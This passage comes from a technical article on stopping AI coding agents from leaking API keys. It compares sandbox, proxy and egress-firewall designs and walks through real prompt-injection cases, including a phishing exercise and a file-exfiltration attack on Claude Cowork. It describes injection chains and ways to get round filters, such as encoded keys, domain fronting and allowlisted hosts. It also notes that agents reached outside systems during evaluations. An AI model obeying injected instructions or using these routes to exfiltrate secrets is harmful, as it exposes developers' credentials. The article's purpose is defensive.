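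Exclusions deliberately let commands run outside the sandbox. Docker and some other common tools don't work inside it, so the documentation suggests excluding the commands that need them. An excluded command has the developer's full access. If it acts on a file in the project folder, as `docker compose` does, the agent can write that file and then run the command outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore advises keeping exclusion patterns narrow. Exclusions can also come from the repository, unless an administrator's settings or a command-line flag has locked the sandbox.

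### The running example, with default and hardened settings

The attack is again the issue comment in which a stranger asks for the key in .env. For the first run, the developer has turned on the sandbox in auto-allow mode, which lets sandboxed commands run without approval, and changed nothing else.

The agent runs `gh issue view 42`. The allowlist is empty, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow GitHub, and the developer approves. The issue contains the hidden instruction. If the model follows it, the agent prints .env, which the sandbox allows because commands can read the project folder. The key is now in the model's context, so it has already reached the company that runs the model. The agent then runs a command to send the key to the stranger's server. That server isn't on the proxy's allowlist, so Claude Code asks the developer whether to allow it.

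If the developer says no, the attack stops at the third control point, opening the connection. This improves on the five-line policy from the previous section because the prompt names an unfamiliar host, which is easier to judge than a long command, and appears even if the code that sends the key is buried in a test file. But the developer still has to decide, and the prompt looks much like the one for GitHub that they approved a minute earlier.

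For the second run, the developer moves the key from .env to an environment variable and starts Claude Code with these settings, shown in simplified form:

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `failIfUnavailable` | true | Claude Code exits if the sandbox can't start |
| `allowUnsandboxedCommands` | false | The agent can't rerun commands outside |
| `allowedDomains` | GitHub's API, the model provider's API | Commands can reach these hosts |
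| `strictAllowlist` | true | The proxy refuses all other hosts without a prompt |
| Permission rule | Deny Read on .env | Neither the file tool nor a shell command can open it |
| `credentials` | Mask the model key and the GitHub token, each for its own host | Commands see placeholders |
| `tlsTerminate` | On | The proxy can insert the real values |

They should go in managed settings or a file that the developer names with the `--settings` flag. Claude Code then ignores settings in the repository's files that would loosen the sandbox.

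The agent fetches the issue as before but cannot read .env, so the attack stops at the first control point, reading the secret. If the model reads the environment variables instead, it finds a placeholder. If it tries to send the placeholder to the stranger, the proxy blocks the request without showing the developer a prompt they could misjudge. `npm test` can still use the key if the application takes it from the environment and its network library uses the proxy.

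Other secrets need their own entries. With these settings alone, the Read tool could still open an SSH key in the home directory, and hooks and MCP servers may inherit the masked variable's real value. Anthropic offers another setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, to strip credentials from every process Claude Code starts.

The hardened version also takes more work to maintain, because every new package registry or service needs an entry. On macOS, `gh` may fail to verify certificates inside the sandbox, and the suggested fix is to run it outside the sandbox, which restores its full access and its stored credentials. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", which seems fair for this configuration. The defaults need much less maintenance but leave the key readable.

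### The 84 percent fall in permission prompts

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal usage.

This is good evidence that the sandbox addresses approval fatigue, at least among Anthropic's own staff. A developer with 16 decisions can probably give each one more thought than a developer with 100. But Anthropic hasn't published the number of users or commands behind the figure, or said how the sandbox was configured. Other companies' projects may need more hosts and more exclusions, which would lead to more prompts.

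The 84 percent drop in prompts also measures convenience. It happens because Claude Code automatically approves sandboxed commands, including harmful ones that stay within the sandbox's limits, such as printing .env. We therefore can't tell from the figure whether fewer keys leak. For that we would want to know how many harmful commands people caught in the prompts that disappeared, and how many they catch in those that remain. Users approved prompts so readily before that the first number may be small.

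### Codex CLI: network off by default

The open-source Codex CLI applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. In a folder under version control, commands can write only in the project folder and temporary folders and have no network access. If a command needs the network, Codex asks the developer.

Codex confines commands much as Claude Code does. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap together with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists Landlock as a fallback for compatibility. Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files, and it doesn't need the namespaces that bubblewrap sets up and some containers forbid. If Codex can't enforce the selected policy on macOS, it refuses to run the command. On Linux and Windows, it also refuses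 certain policies that the available sandbox can't express. This is a better default than Claude Code's, which is to run the command anyway.

In the running example, fetching the issue requires the developer's approval because it uses the network. The agent can then read .env, since the file is in the project folder. A command that tries to send the key has no network connection, so the attack again stops at the third control point unless the developer approves network access for that command. Codex can also pass these approval requests to a reviewer model, which checks for exfiltration and attempts to find credentials, among other things. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

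To keep the key from being read at all, the developer can add a permission profile, a named set of file and network rules, that denies every .env file in the project. Two details in OpenAI's documentation, which describes profiles as a beta feature, could undo this rule:

- **Search depth.** On Linux and Windows, Codex may need to search for matching files before the sandbox starts, and the developer sets how many folders deep the search goes. A .env file below that depth would presumably stay readable.
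- **Older settings.** Profiles don't combine with Codex's earlier sandbox settings. If a line setting `sandbox_mode` remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex uses the older settings instead of the chosen default profile, unless an administrator's list of allowed profiles overrides this.

OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* describes a filter that removes environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. It would catch `OPENAI_API_KEY` but miss a database password stored in `DATABASE_URL`. The developer can instead list the variables that commands may receive. Codex's cloud version makes configured secrets available only while it sets up the environment and removes them before the agent starts, so a prompt injection can't make the agent leak them.

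Codex's sandbox, like Claude Code's, covers local commands. MCP servers and connectors to other applications have separate controls. By default, web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes this as a way to reduce exposure to prompt injection but warns that the results are still untrusted.

Codex's default is less helpful for the many tasks that need some network access. Turning on network access lets commands connect to any host. Codex has a filtering proxy, `network_proxy`, but it is off by default. Enabling the proxy alone doesn't grant network access, so a developer has to turn on both settings to get filtered access.

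When both are on, the proxy permits only the domains on the developer's allowlist, and deny rules always override allow rules. It blocks local and private addresses unless the developer makes an exception. If it can't look up a hostname to check for such an address, it blocks the connection.

The proxy can also restrict HTTP methods. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which programs normally use to read data rather than send it. This mode disables SOCKS5, a general relay protocol for programs that don't use HTTP proxies, because the proxy can't check whether SOCKS5 traffic is read-only. HTTPS encrypts the method along with the rest of the request, so Codex's proxy has an option to intercept TLS, which is also off by default.

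Limited mode helps prevent uploads to a permitted site, but an agent can still leak a key by putting it in the URL of a GET request.

### What a hostname check can't see

Without TLS interception, both proxies allow or block connections based on the hostname the client supplies. They can't distinguish downloading a package from uploading a file to the same host, except perhaps by size. They also can't distinguish the developer's account from a stranger's, so data can leak through an allowlisted host.

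The hostname may not be the true destination. Large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, and some let a client name a permitted site when it opens the connection and a different site inside the encrypted request. This technique is called domain fronting, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use it to reach unlisted hosts. A proxy that intercepts TLS can compare the two names and block the request if they differ.

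A filtering proxy can also be vulnerable to DNS rebinding, in which an attacker who controls a permitted domain changes its address after the security check so that the name leads to a machine on the private network. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because that would require the proxy to keep the checked address until it connects. It recommends a lower-level network control where hostile DNS is a concern. Rebinding matters more for reaching internal services than for sending a key to an outsider, who would already need a permitted name.

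Turning on `tlsTerminate` in Claude Code lets the proxy insert masked credentials, but the proxy still doesn't scan requests for other secrets. An organisation that wants this scanning can replace the built-in proxy with its own, but the replacement then has to provide the allowlist, prompts and local-address check, because Claude Code's versions no longer apply to traffic that goes there. The settings also have separate ports for HTTP and SOCKS proxies, and a command can connect to either, so a custom proxy on only one port leaves traffic through the other unscanned.

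## Two leaks at Anthropic through routes that were open

A filtering proxy that enforces its allowlist perfectly can still let a key out if an attacker can store stolen data on a permitted host. Anthropic's May 2026 account of how it contains its agents describes how files could leave a virtual machine this way, through the company's own API. It also describes a staged attack in which Claude Code sent cloud credentials to an outside server because an employee had unknowingly asked it to.

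### The phishing exercise

In February 2026, a researcher testing Anthropic's internal security emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, and the prompt read like a list of setup steps. One step had Claude read the AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Over 25 repeats, Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

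Claude usually does much better than this against prompt injection. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1 percent of single attempts and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable with the exercise's, which came from repeating one prompt that had already worked. Repeating that prompt also can't measure how many employees would fall for the email.

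Still, the source of the instruction probably explains much of the gap. Defences against prompt injection rely on the model following its user and treating web pages and tool output as data. Here the attacker's instruction arrived as the user's request, so nothing marked it as untrustworthy. Anthropic says a classifier would have found nothing anomalous, and that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

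That seems a little generous to the model. A request to send a credentials file to an unfamiliar server is odd whoever makes it, and a model could prompt the user to confirm. But developers sometimes have to give a key to a new service, so prompts for every such request would interrupt legitimate work. A deceived user would probably confirm anyway. Approval prompts have the same weakness, because the person reading them has already agreed to run the script.

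Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have kept the credentials from leaking. If Claude can't open the credentials file, it can't send what's in it. An egress firewall can also block the connection to the outside server, but it has to do so without asking the employee, who may well approve the connection if they expect the script to contact a server. Anthropic's `allowManagedDomainsOnly` setting does this.

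Both limits belong in settings that only an administrator can change, since an attacker who can talk an employee into running a prompt can probably talk them into changing a setting first.

After the exercise, the team posted the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to the thread so that the team could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

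### Files leaving Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. It runs commands in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's login credentials stay outside it. A proxy lets the machine reach only the hosts on an allowlist, which has to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's API.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how this one entry could leak files. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a document contained hidden instructions and an API key from the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload a user's file to the attacker's account through the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service. No step required the user's approval. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a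 similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

The proxy allowed the upload because the hostname was on its list. The API key determined which account received the file, and a hostname check doesn't cover the key. A log might not have revealed the theft either, because it would show this kind of leak as a successful, authorised API call. The virtual machine also kept out the monitoring software that companies install on employees' computers.

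Anthropic already knew about this route. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in Claude's online code sandbox and reported it on 25 October 2025. According to his write-up, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, then acknowledged on 30 October that it should not have. PromptArmor says the flaw was still unfixed when Cowork launched. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic began updating the virtual machine after PromptArmor's disclosure.

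Anthropic's fix for Cowork works much like Rehberger's earlier suggestion that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Each virtual machine receives a session token, a temporary credential with reduced permissions. A proxy inside the machine intercepts TLS traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects any request with an attacker's key. If an injected instruction makes Claude upload a file with the session token, the file should end up in the user's account. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data.

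Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But an agent with full control of the machine might be able to tamper with the proxy. Anthropic says two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would survive such a takeover.

Anthropic also advises caution about custom software, because its own allowlist proxy failed while standard components such as the hypervisor did not. The advice is sensible in general but doesn't fit this case very well, because the proxy correctly applied a rule that was too broad. A mature proxy with the same rule would also have allowed the upload.

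### What three allowed domains permit

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant". Allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach through it. In Cowork's case, allowing api.anthropic.com meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account.

Anthropic warned in its sandbox documentation in October 2025 that allowing broad domains such as github.com might permit exfiltration, and the s1ngularity attackers had sent stolen secrets to GitHub two months earlier. But Anthropic mistakenly didn't apply the same suspicion to its own API.

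An agent may also look for open routes without an attacker's help. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that agents had reached outside organisations' systems during security evaluations, though these agents had been given hacking tasks and ran without the usual safeguards.

A developer can check an allowlist by asking, for each host, whether any account holder can send data there. *Your Agents Need Boundaries* (Jiang, 2025) gives a sample policy with three public domains. Jiang works at Coder, which sells development environments.

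| Domain | Purpose in the policy | Can any account holder send data there? |
|---|---|---|
| `api.github.com` | Repository access | Yes, by creating repositories, issues or comments |
| `pypi.org` | Python packages | Not by publishing a package, which uses another host |
| `npmjs.com` | JavaScript packages | Not by publishing a package, which uses another host |

Only GitHub clearly fails this test, but the package sites become riskier once the developer adds the hosts that installs need. The developer has to add registry.npmjs.org so that npm can download packages, but npm also publishes packages there. Python's installer finds packages on pypi.org but downloads most files from files.pythonhosted.org. According to PyPI's *Upload API*, uploads go to upload.pypi.org, so an exact entry for pypi.org blocks uploads, but a wildcard entry for all its subdomains would allow them.

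In Jiang's example, the firewall blocks a prompt injection from sending data to an unlisted domain. To stop an injection from posting the data on GitHub, the same policy would also have to restrict what the agent could do there.

### Rules by method, path and account

A proxy that intercepts TLS can apply rules to individual requests. A rule on the HTTP method, as in Codex's limited mode, can allow downloads from registry.npmjs.org while blocking uploads. A rule on the path, the part of the address after the hostname, can limit the agent to one repository or one API function. A rule can also apply to the account, as in Cowork's fix.

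Some services help customers enforce account rules. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes a header that a company's proxy can add to every request, listing the organisations whose accounts are allowed. Anthropic's servers refuse any request whose API key or login belongs to another organisation. The proxy has to overwrite any existing copy of the header, since an agent could otherwise supply its own list. Microsoft's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026) lists similar controls for ChatGPT and GitHub. Each service needs its own header, and the method works only with services that support one.

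An account rule isn't always enough. Files in a user's Anthropic account are private, but an agent can publish a key through the developer's own GitHub account, much as the s1ngularity script did. The firewall therefore also needs rules on the methods and paths of GitHub requests.

Anthropic built a more specific control for pushing code from the web version of Claude Code. The agent's git client uses a limited credential to connect to a proxy. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token only after checking what the client is sending, including whether it is pushing to the configured branch. To enforce a rule this precise, Anthropic had to build a service that can interpret git operations.

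### httpjail

Coder's httpjail, an early open-source example of request-level rules, came out in September 2025. The developer starts the agent through httpjail, which then controls web requests from the agent and every process it starts. Coder's *httpjail*, the tool's manual, describes how this works on Linux:

1. httpjail puts the agent in a separate network environment and redirects all its web traffic to a local proxy.
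2. It answers every DNS lookup from the agent with a dummy address, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up.
3. The proxy decrypts each HTTPS request, using certificates that httpjail generates.
4. It passes the URL, method, host and path to a rule, which the developer can write in JavaScript.
5. If the rule returns true, the proxy looks up the real address and forwards the request. Otherwise the agent receives an error.

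For the running example, with a made-up repository called `acme/shop`, the rule might look like this:

```
(r.host === 'api.github.com' && r.method === 'GET'
   && r.path.startsWith('/repos/acme/shop/'))
|| (r.host === 'registry.npmjs.org' && r.method === 'GET')
|| (r.host === 'api.anthropic.com' && r.method === 'POST'
   && r.path === '/v1/messages')
```

The agent can read the project's issues and install packages, but it can't post comments or publish packages. The last condition allows calls to the model, which are POST requests to that path according to Anthropic's *LLM gateway protocol*. A simple read-only policy would block these calls and stop the agent from working.

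The rule would also block uploads to the Files API, because they use a different path. But it wouldn't fully close the route used in the Cowork incident. httpjail doesn't pass request headers to its rules, so a rule can't check whose API key a request carries. The agent could still send data to the model under a stranger's key, and the stranger might be able to retrieve some of it through their account.

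httpjail can also cap the size of a request, which Coder intended mainly to prevent the theft of source code. A cap of one kilobyte would stop most source files but leave plenty of room for an API key.

### What request-level rules cost

The delay is trivial. In Coder's benchmarks, a JavaScript rule adds 0.55 to 1.3 milliseconds per request, and a separate program that keeps running between requests takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

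Writing the rules takes much more effort, because the developer has to know which requests each tool makes. The rule above would block the first step of the running example, `gh issue view 42`, because that command uses GitHub's GraphQL interface, which receives both reads and writes as POST requests to a single path. They differ only in the request body, which httpjail's rules can't check. Allowing that path would let the agent write anything its token permits, so the developer would have to make the agent fetch issues through GitHub's REST interface. npm needs only an exception for its security audit, which sends a POST request to the registry.

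httpjail's request log helps with this work. A developer can run a normal task on a test project with everything allowed, see which addresses it uses, and write rules for those. The rules will need changes whenever a tool or service changes its requests. httpjail reloads a rule file as soon as someone edits it, which is convenient for testing but means the file should be somewhere the agent can't write.

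On Linux, httpjail needs administrator rights for full isolation. On macOS, it only sets proxy variables, so programs can ignore it, and it doesn't intercept DNS lookups. Programs also have to trust httpjail's certificates. Most command-line tools accept them through environment variables, but on macOS the developer has to add the certificate to the system keychain for programs written in Go, including `gh`.

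httpjail now seems close to dormant. NewReleases' *github coder/httpjail v0.3.0* shows that Coder fixed two ways around the filter early on, one involving the header that names the host and one involving DNS. Version 0.6.1, in NewReleases' *github coder/httpjail v0.6.1*, dates from late December 2025 and appears to be the latest release. The last code change in Ecosyste.ms' *httpjail*, an index entry from 11 February 2026, was on 3 February, so there may have been later work that it misses. The manual still calls the tool experimental. Its code is in the public domain, so anyone could take it over, but a team that needs regular security fixes should probably choose something else. NVIDIA's open-source OpenShell, for example, also supports rules on paths.

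Coder has moved on to a commercial successor built on httpjail, first called Agent Boundaries and now Agent Firewall. Coder's *Rules Engine* says that Agent Firewall comes with a paid licence and supports rules on methods, domains and paths. A rule that leaves out the method and path allows every method and path. But the sample configuration for Claude Code in Coder's *Agent Firewall* lists only whole domains, including api.anthropic.com, so a developer who copies it also permits uploads to the Files API unless another control checks the account.

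## Pipelock: scanning outbound traffic for secrets

httpjail's rules can't distinguish a GitHub comment that describes a bug from one that contains an API key, because they don't see the request body. Pipelock, an open-source egress firewall for agents, can search a request's address, headers and body for text that looks like a secret. Its developer, Joshua Waldrep, updates it often. It had 48 patterns for known kinds of secret in May 2026 and has 65 in version 3.7.0. The scanning and isolation features are free under the Apache 2.0 licence.

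### The agent has the keys and the proxy has the network

Leaking a secret requires access to both the secret and the network, so Pipelock's design splits that access between two processes. The agent has the developer's keys but can reach the network only through a proxy, which doesn't store those keys. The proxy scans every request and then forwards or refuses it. NVIDIA OpenShell and Docker Sandboxes instead keep the real key with the proxy.

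In Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, Waldrep says most agent-security tools are libraries or wrappers that the agent has to call, so a misled agent can stop calling them. A proxy outside the agent avoids this problem only if something stops the agent from connecting directly, and installing Pipelock doesn't block direct connections.

Setting the proxy variables isn't enough either, because a command can start another program without passing them on. Developers also often exempt internal hosts from the proxy. If one of those hosts has its own internet connection, as an internal model gateway would, data can leave through it unscanned.

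Waldrep's own systems had a version of this problem. *Per-Pod NetworkPolicy in Practice* (Waldrep, 2026) describes five agents on a Kubernetes cluster, each in the same pod as its copy of Pipelock. A pod is a group of containers that share one network, so a rule that cut off the agent would also have cut off Pipelock. The pods kept their open internet access for months, and Waldrep calls the protection they had "advisory". Waldrep then moved each copy of Pipelock to its own pod and let the agents connect only to those copies, which took about a working day. Other users probably run Pipelock in the same pod as the agent too, since its developer did.

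Version 3.7.0 includes commands that set up the isolation, but the user still has to choose one and run it. `pipelock sandbox` restricts the agent's file access and, on Linux, gives it a private network. The Linux-only `pipelock contain` runs the operator, the proxy and the agent under three separate user accounts and lets the agent connect out only through the proxy. Pipelock can also generate a Docker configuration that puts the agent on an internal network. Waldrep's *Pipelock Agent Egress Control* describes a GitHub Action that runs the agent in a private network with Pipelock as the exit.

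Some containers don't allow private networks. A best-effort option can then start the agent without one, but programs may bypass the proxy, so Pipelock labels the launch accordingly. `pipelock verify-install` includes a test for direct connections, which seems worth running after any network change.

### One request through the scanner

Suppose the stranger's hidden instruction has worked. The agent has read .env and now requests a page on the stranger's server, with the model provider's key in the address. The developer has isolated the agent, turned on TLS interception and left Pipelock in its default "balanced" mode. Version 3.7.0 checks the request in roughly this order:

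1. **Form.** Pipelock checks the length of the address and looks for malformed or disguised parts. This one is short and ordinary, so it passes.
2. **Destination.** Pipelock compares the host with its allowlist and blocklist. In "strict" mode, which permits only allowlisted domains, the request would stop here. In balanced mode it continues, because nobody has put the stranger's server on the blocklist.
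3. **Known secrets.** Pipelock searches for its 65 patterns, in plain and encoded form. The key has its provider's usual prefix, so it matches, and Pipelock blocks the request.
4. **Entropy.** If no pattern had matched, Pipelock would look for parts of the address that seem too random to be ordinary text.
5. **Address lookup.** Pipelock looks up the host and refuses the connection if the name leads to a private network.
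6. **Rate and volume.** Pipelock counts the requests and bytes sent to each domain and refuses any that exceed the limit.

Pipelock searches a request for secrets before looking up the hostname, because a key hidden in the hostname would leak through the lookup itself, even if the proxy then refused to connect.

The pattern search works well for keys with a fixed prefix. An early Pipelock pattern for Anthropic keys, for example, matched `sk-ant-` followed by at least ten characters. Card and bank numbers have no such prefix, and a 16-digit order number can look like a card number, so Pipelock also calculates checksums for possible card and bank numbers. The Luhn formula for payment cards rejects nine in ten random numbers, and the check on international bank account numbers rejects about 96 in 97. Many API keys have no checksum that an outsider can verify, so this step mostly prevents false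 alarms about financial data.

Encodings such as base64 hide a key's prefix by rewriting the key in a different set of characters. Help Net Security reports that Pipelock decodes base64, hexadecimal and URL encoding, and handles Unicode tricks such as look-alike characters.

Pipelock's core rules let a provider's key go to that provider, because blocking every key would stop the agent from calling its model. This exception seems to check which company issued the key but not whose account it belongs to, so an upload to Anthropic under an attacker's own key, as in the Cowork demonstration, might pass. A developer can block such uploads with a separate request policy that denies the upload path. Request policies can also match individual GraphQL operations, which httpjail's rules can't, so a developer could allow `gh issue view 42` but deny the operation that posts a comment.

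Pipelock blocks any request it can't finish checking. Help Net Security lists the causes as timeouts, parsing errors, oversized bodies and compressed content that the scanner can't read. This means an attacker can't get a key through by overloading the scanner, but some large legitimate uploads will also fail.

Whether Pipelock blocks a match depends on its configuration. The general-purpose preset is set to "warn", while the preset for unattended Claude Code is set to "block". When enforcement is on, a fixed set of core credential checks blocks matches under either preset. For keys outside that set, the developer may see a warning only after the key has been sent. In "audit" mode, Pipelock mostly logs what it finds.

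### Entropy and the size of a key

Shannon entropy measures how unpredictable the characters in a string are. If each character *i* occurs with probability *p*ᵢ, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

In the string `abac`, half the characters are *a*, a quarter are *b* and a quarter are *c*. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits per character. A string that repeats a single letter has an entropy of 0, and the word "documentation" has an entropy of about 3.2.

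A randomly generated key scores higher because every character is equally likely. If the generator picks from 62 letters and digits, each has probability 1/62, and the entropy is log₂ 62, or about 5.95 bits per character. A scanner can only estimate the probabilities from the string itself, which lowers the score of short strings. A random 40-character key typically measures about 4.8 bits per character. Around version 0.2.9, Pipelock's default threshold was 4.5, which would flag nearly all such keys, including those in formats that its patterns didn't cover.

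Some harmless strings also fall below the threshold. Git commit IDs are 40 characters long and look random, but they use only 16 symbols, so they can't score above 4 bits. A 16-character password can't either, because a string of *n* characters scores at most log₂ *n*. Entropy is therefore a reasonable test for long keys but a poor one for the passwords people choose.

A key also contains little data. Forty characters at 5.95 bits of entropy each make 238 bits, or about 30 bytes. If Pipelock's data budget for a domain were one megabyte a day, more than 30,000 such keys would fit within it. To stop one key, the budget would have to be under 30 bytes, which is too small for almost any useful request.

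Rate limits have the same weakness. The default around version 0.2.9 was 60 requests a minute to each domain, and an agent can send a key in one. Pipelock separately checks for secrets split across several requests, but it catches them only if it recognises the pieces.

Budgets slow down bulk theft. At one megabyte a day, copying a 500-megabyte customer database would take 500 days, which gives someone time to notice. That makes budgets worth having, but they aren't a reliable way to protect an API key.

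### What the scanner can miss

Patterns match only the formats that someone has described, so Pipelock, like Gitleaks and TruffleHog, could easily miss a password in a database address. Users can write their own patterns, and around version 0.2.9 they could also give Pipelock a file of their actual secrets to search for. An exact search works for any format, but it requires the proxy to have a copy of the secrets, which undermines the separation that the design depends on.

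A canary token avoids this problem. It is a fake secret with no legitimate use, so if it appears in outbound traffic, something is leaking. If the developer puts one in .env beside the real key, an agent that sends the whole file would trigger an alert even if Pipelock doesn't recognise the real key. The token wouldn't help if the agent sent only the real key.

Transformed keys are harder to detect because a coding agent can write a program that changes a key in many ways, and a scanner can reverse only the ones its developer anticipated. The pattern search cannot detect an encrypted key. According to Pipelock's own table of attacks, balanced mode logs but does not block an encrypted secret in a web address, and it does so only when the entropy check flags the secret. Strict mode offers more protection because it blocks requests to unlisted domains regardless of their content.

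Ordinary tools transform data too. Git compresses the files it uploads, so a scanner would have to unpack git's format to find a key in a pushed commit. Pipelock has a separate command that scans a diff for secrets before the developer commits it.

The proxy also can't scan the contents of encrypted traffic without TLS interception, which is off by default. Pipelock's *Security Policy* says that security without interception comes from separating the secrets from the network, but this separation doesn't stop a request that the proxy forwards unread. In the running example, with balanced mode and no interception, Pipelock would check the name of the stranger's server, find no rule against it and open an encrypted tunnel, through which the key would pass unscanned. For a developer who doesn't want to manage certificates, strict mode is therefore probably the better choice.

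Pipelock also has a fetch service that retrieves web pages for the agent. Because Pipelock makes the HTTPS connection itself, it can scan the full address without interception, but this only works for programs that use the service.

Some programs stop working when Pipelock intercepts their traffic. This happened to a browser tool on Waldrep's cluster, so Waldrep moved it to its own pod with a direct internet connection. Pipelock still scans the addresses that the agent passes to the tool, but not the tool's own traffic.

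### The cost of false alarms

Plenty of legitimate web traffic looks random, including session identifiers and signed download links. Even a low error rate can cause frequent interruptions. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 legitimate requests a day and the scanner wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of them:

2,000 × 0.005 = 10 false blocks a day

A team of 20 developers would see 200 false blocks a day. If each developer's agent makes one real attempt to leak a key in a year of 250 working days, the team will see 2,500 false blocks for every real attempt. These numbers are illustrative, but real leaks are probably rare enough that false blocks would outnumber them under most plausible assumptions.

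People who see that many false blocks will probably start adding exceptions carelessly, much as Claude Code users stopped reading permission prompts. A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task. `pipelock explain` helps developers avoid careless exceptions by showing the rule behind a block and the narrowest setting that would allow the request. They can then exempt one address from one check and leave the rest of the scanner on.

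### agent-egress-bench

Waldrep also wrote agent-egress-bench, a public set of test cases for firewalls of this kind. *We built a test corpus for AI agent egress security tools* describes the first version, which had 56 attacks a tool should block and 16 harmless cases it should allow. A small program called a runner feeds each case to the tool and records whether the tool blocks it. The benchmark tests only what happens to the traffic, on the assumption that the model has already failed.

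The corpus later grew to 151 cases, 37 of them harmless. Waldrep's *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn* reports four measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Importance for leaked keys |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Attacks that the tool blocked | Shows whether the key got out |
| False positives | Harmless cases that the tool blocked | Shows how disruptive the tool is |
| Detection | Attacks whose type the tool identified | Helps with investigation |
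| Evidence | Attacks for which the tool produced a structured record | Helps with investigation |

Pipelock 2.1.2 contained 96.2 percent of attacks in the applicable cases and 89.4 percent in the full corpus, with no false positives. Nine cases were not applicable because they needed a DNS setup that the automated run lacked. The full-corpus figure is a useful check because a runner skips any case that a tool doesn't claim to support, so a tool with few features could score very well on the applicable cases alone.

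Pipelock scored lowest on request bodies, at 50 percent. Waldrep attributes the misses to secrets encoded more than once. The test is realistic, since the s1ngularity script also encoded its stolen data twice. Waldrep had planned a fix, and these scores are for a version older than the one Help Net Security covered in May, so they may not apply to version 3.7.0.

The false-positive result is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only 37 harmless requests. A scanner that wrongly blocked 8 percent of harmless requests would still have about a 5 percent chance of letting all 37 through. For the agent with 2,000 requests a day, that rate would mean 160 false blocks daily. The real rate is probably much lower, particularly if the harmless cases are deliberately tricky, but a developer would learn more from running Pipelock in audit mode on a week of their own traffic.

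Waldrep both built Pipelock and chose the attacks, so the cases probably reflect the threats Pipelock was designed to stop. Waldrep published the misses and invited other developers to submit cases and scores, but when the 151-case results came out, Pipelock was the only tool on the scoreboard. No independent test of Pipelock seems to have appeared since. The benchmark tests the scanner's decisions but not the network isolation, so a tool could score 100 percent and still be easy to bypass on a badly configured machine.

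### What a signed receipt proves

Pipelock can record each decision in a signed receipt, which includes the verdict and a fingerprint of the policy in force. The log links its records through hashes, so altering or removing one breaks the chain. A reviewer with the public key can check the signatures offline. In the project's own test, version 3.7.0 handled one million requests without losing a receipt.

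A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, so its value as evidence depends on who holds the key. If the agent held it, a prompt injection might get the agent to sign a false account of what it did. Pipelock keeps the key in its own process, but Waldrep points out that this protection disappears if Pipelock and the agent run under the same user account.

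The organisation that runs Pipelock also controls the signing key, so a receipt doesn't prove the organisation is honest. Pipelock can record checkpoints in Rekor, a public log, which would make the history harder to rewrite later. The project says it is still testing whether an outsider can verify this end to end.

Receipts don't show that the scanner was right, either. If Pipelock misses an encoded key and lets it through, it can still produce a valid receipt for the allowed request. Receipts also don't cover connections that bypassed the proxy. After a suspected leak, a developer could use them to find out which hosts the agent contacted, if the setting requiring receipts for allowed requests was on. But the lack of a suspicious entry isn't a good reason to leave an exposed key active.

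### Claw Patrol

Deno's *Claw Patrol* (May 2026) introduces an open-source firewall that inspects operations instead of searching for secrets. Deno, which makes a JavaScript runtime, built it for agents that work on the company's production systems. Pipelock usually runs on the same machine or cluster as the agent, whereas Claw Patrol is a gateway that the agent reaches through an encrypted tunnel and can use to reach private networks. The gateway decrypts traffic and can interpret database and Kubernetes commands as well as web requests, so a rule can let an agent read a table but not delete it. It can also refer a request to a model, a person or both. The gateway keeps the real keys and injects them into the agent's requests, while the rules limit what the agent can do with them. AI Engineer (2026), summarizing a talk on the tool, treats these as separate problems. Pipelock's scanner is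 more useful where the agent must hold secrets itself. At launch, Deno described Claw Patrol as alpha software that supported only the protocols the company needed.

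## NVIDIA OpenShell and Docker Sandboxes: adding the key outside the sandbox

Pipelock has to recognise a key that the agent already holds, and the agent can hide that key by encrypting it. Credential injection avoids this problem by adding the real key outside the sandbox, so the agent never holds it. Claude Code has an experimental `mask` mode that does this. In Docker Sandboxes and NVIDIA's OpenShell, which is licensed under Apache 2.0, it is the normal way for an agent to use a key.

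### One model request through OpenShell

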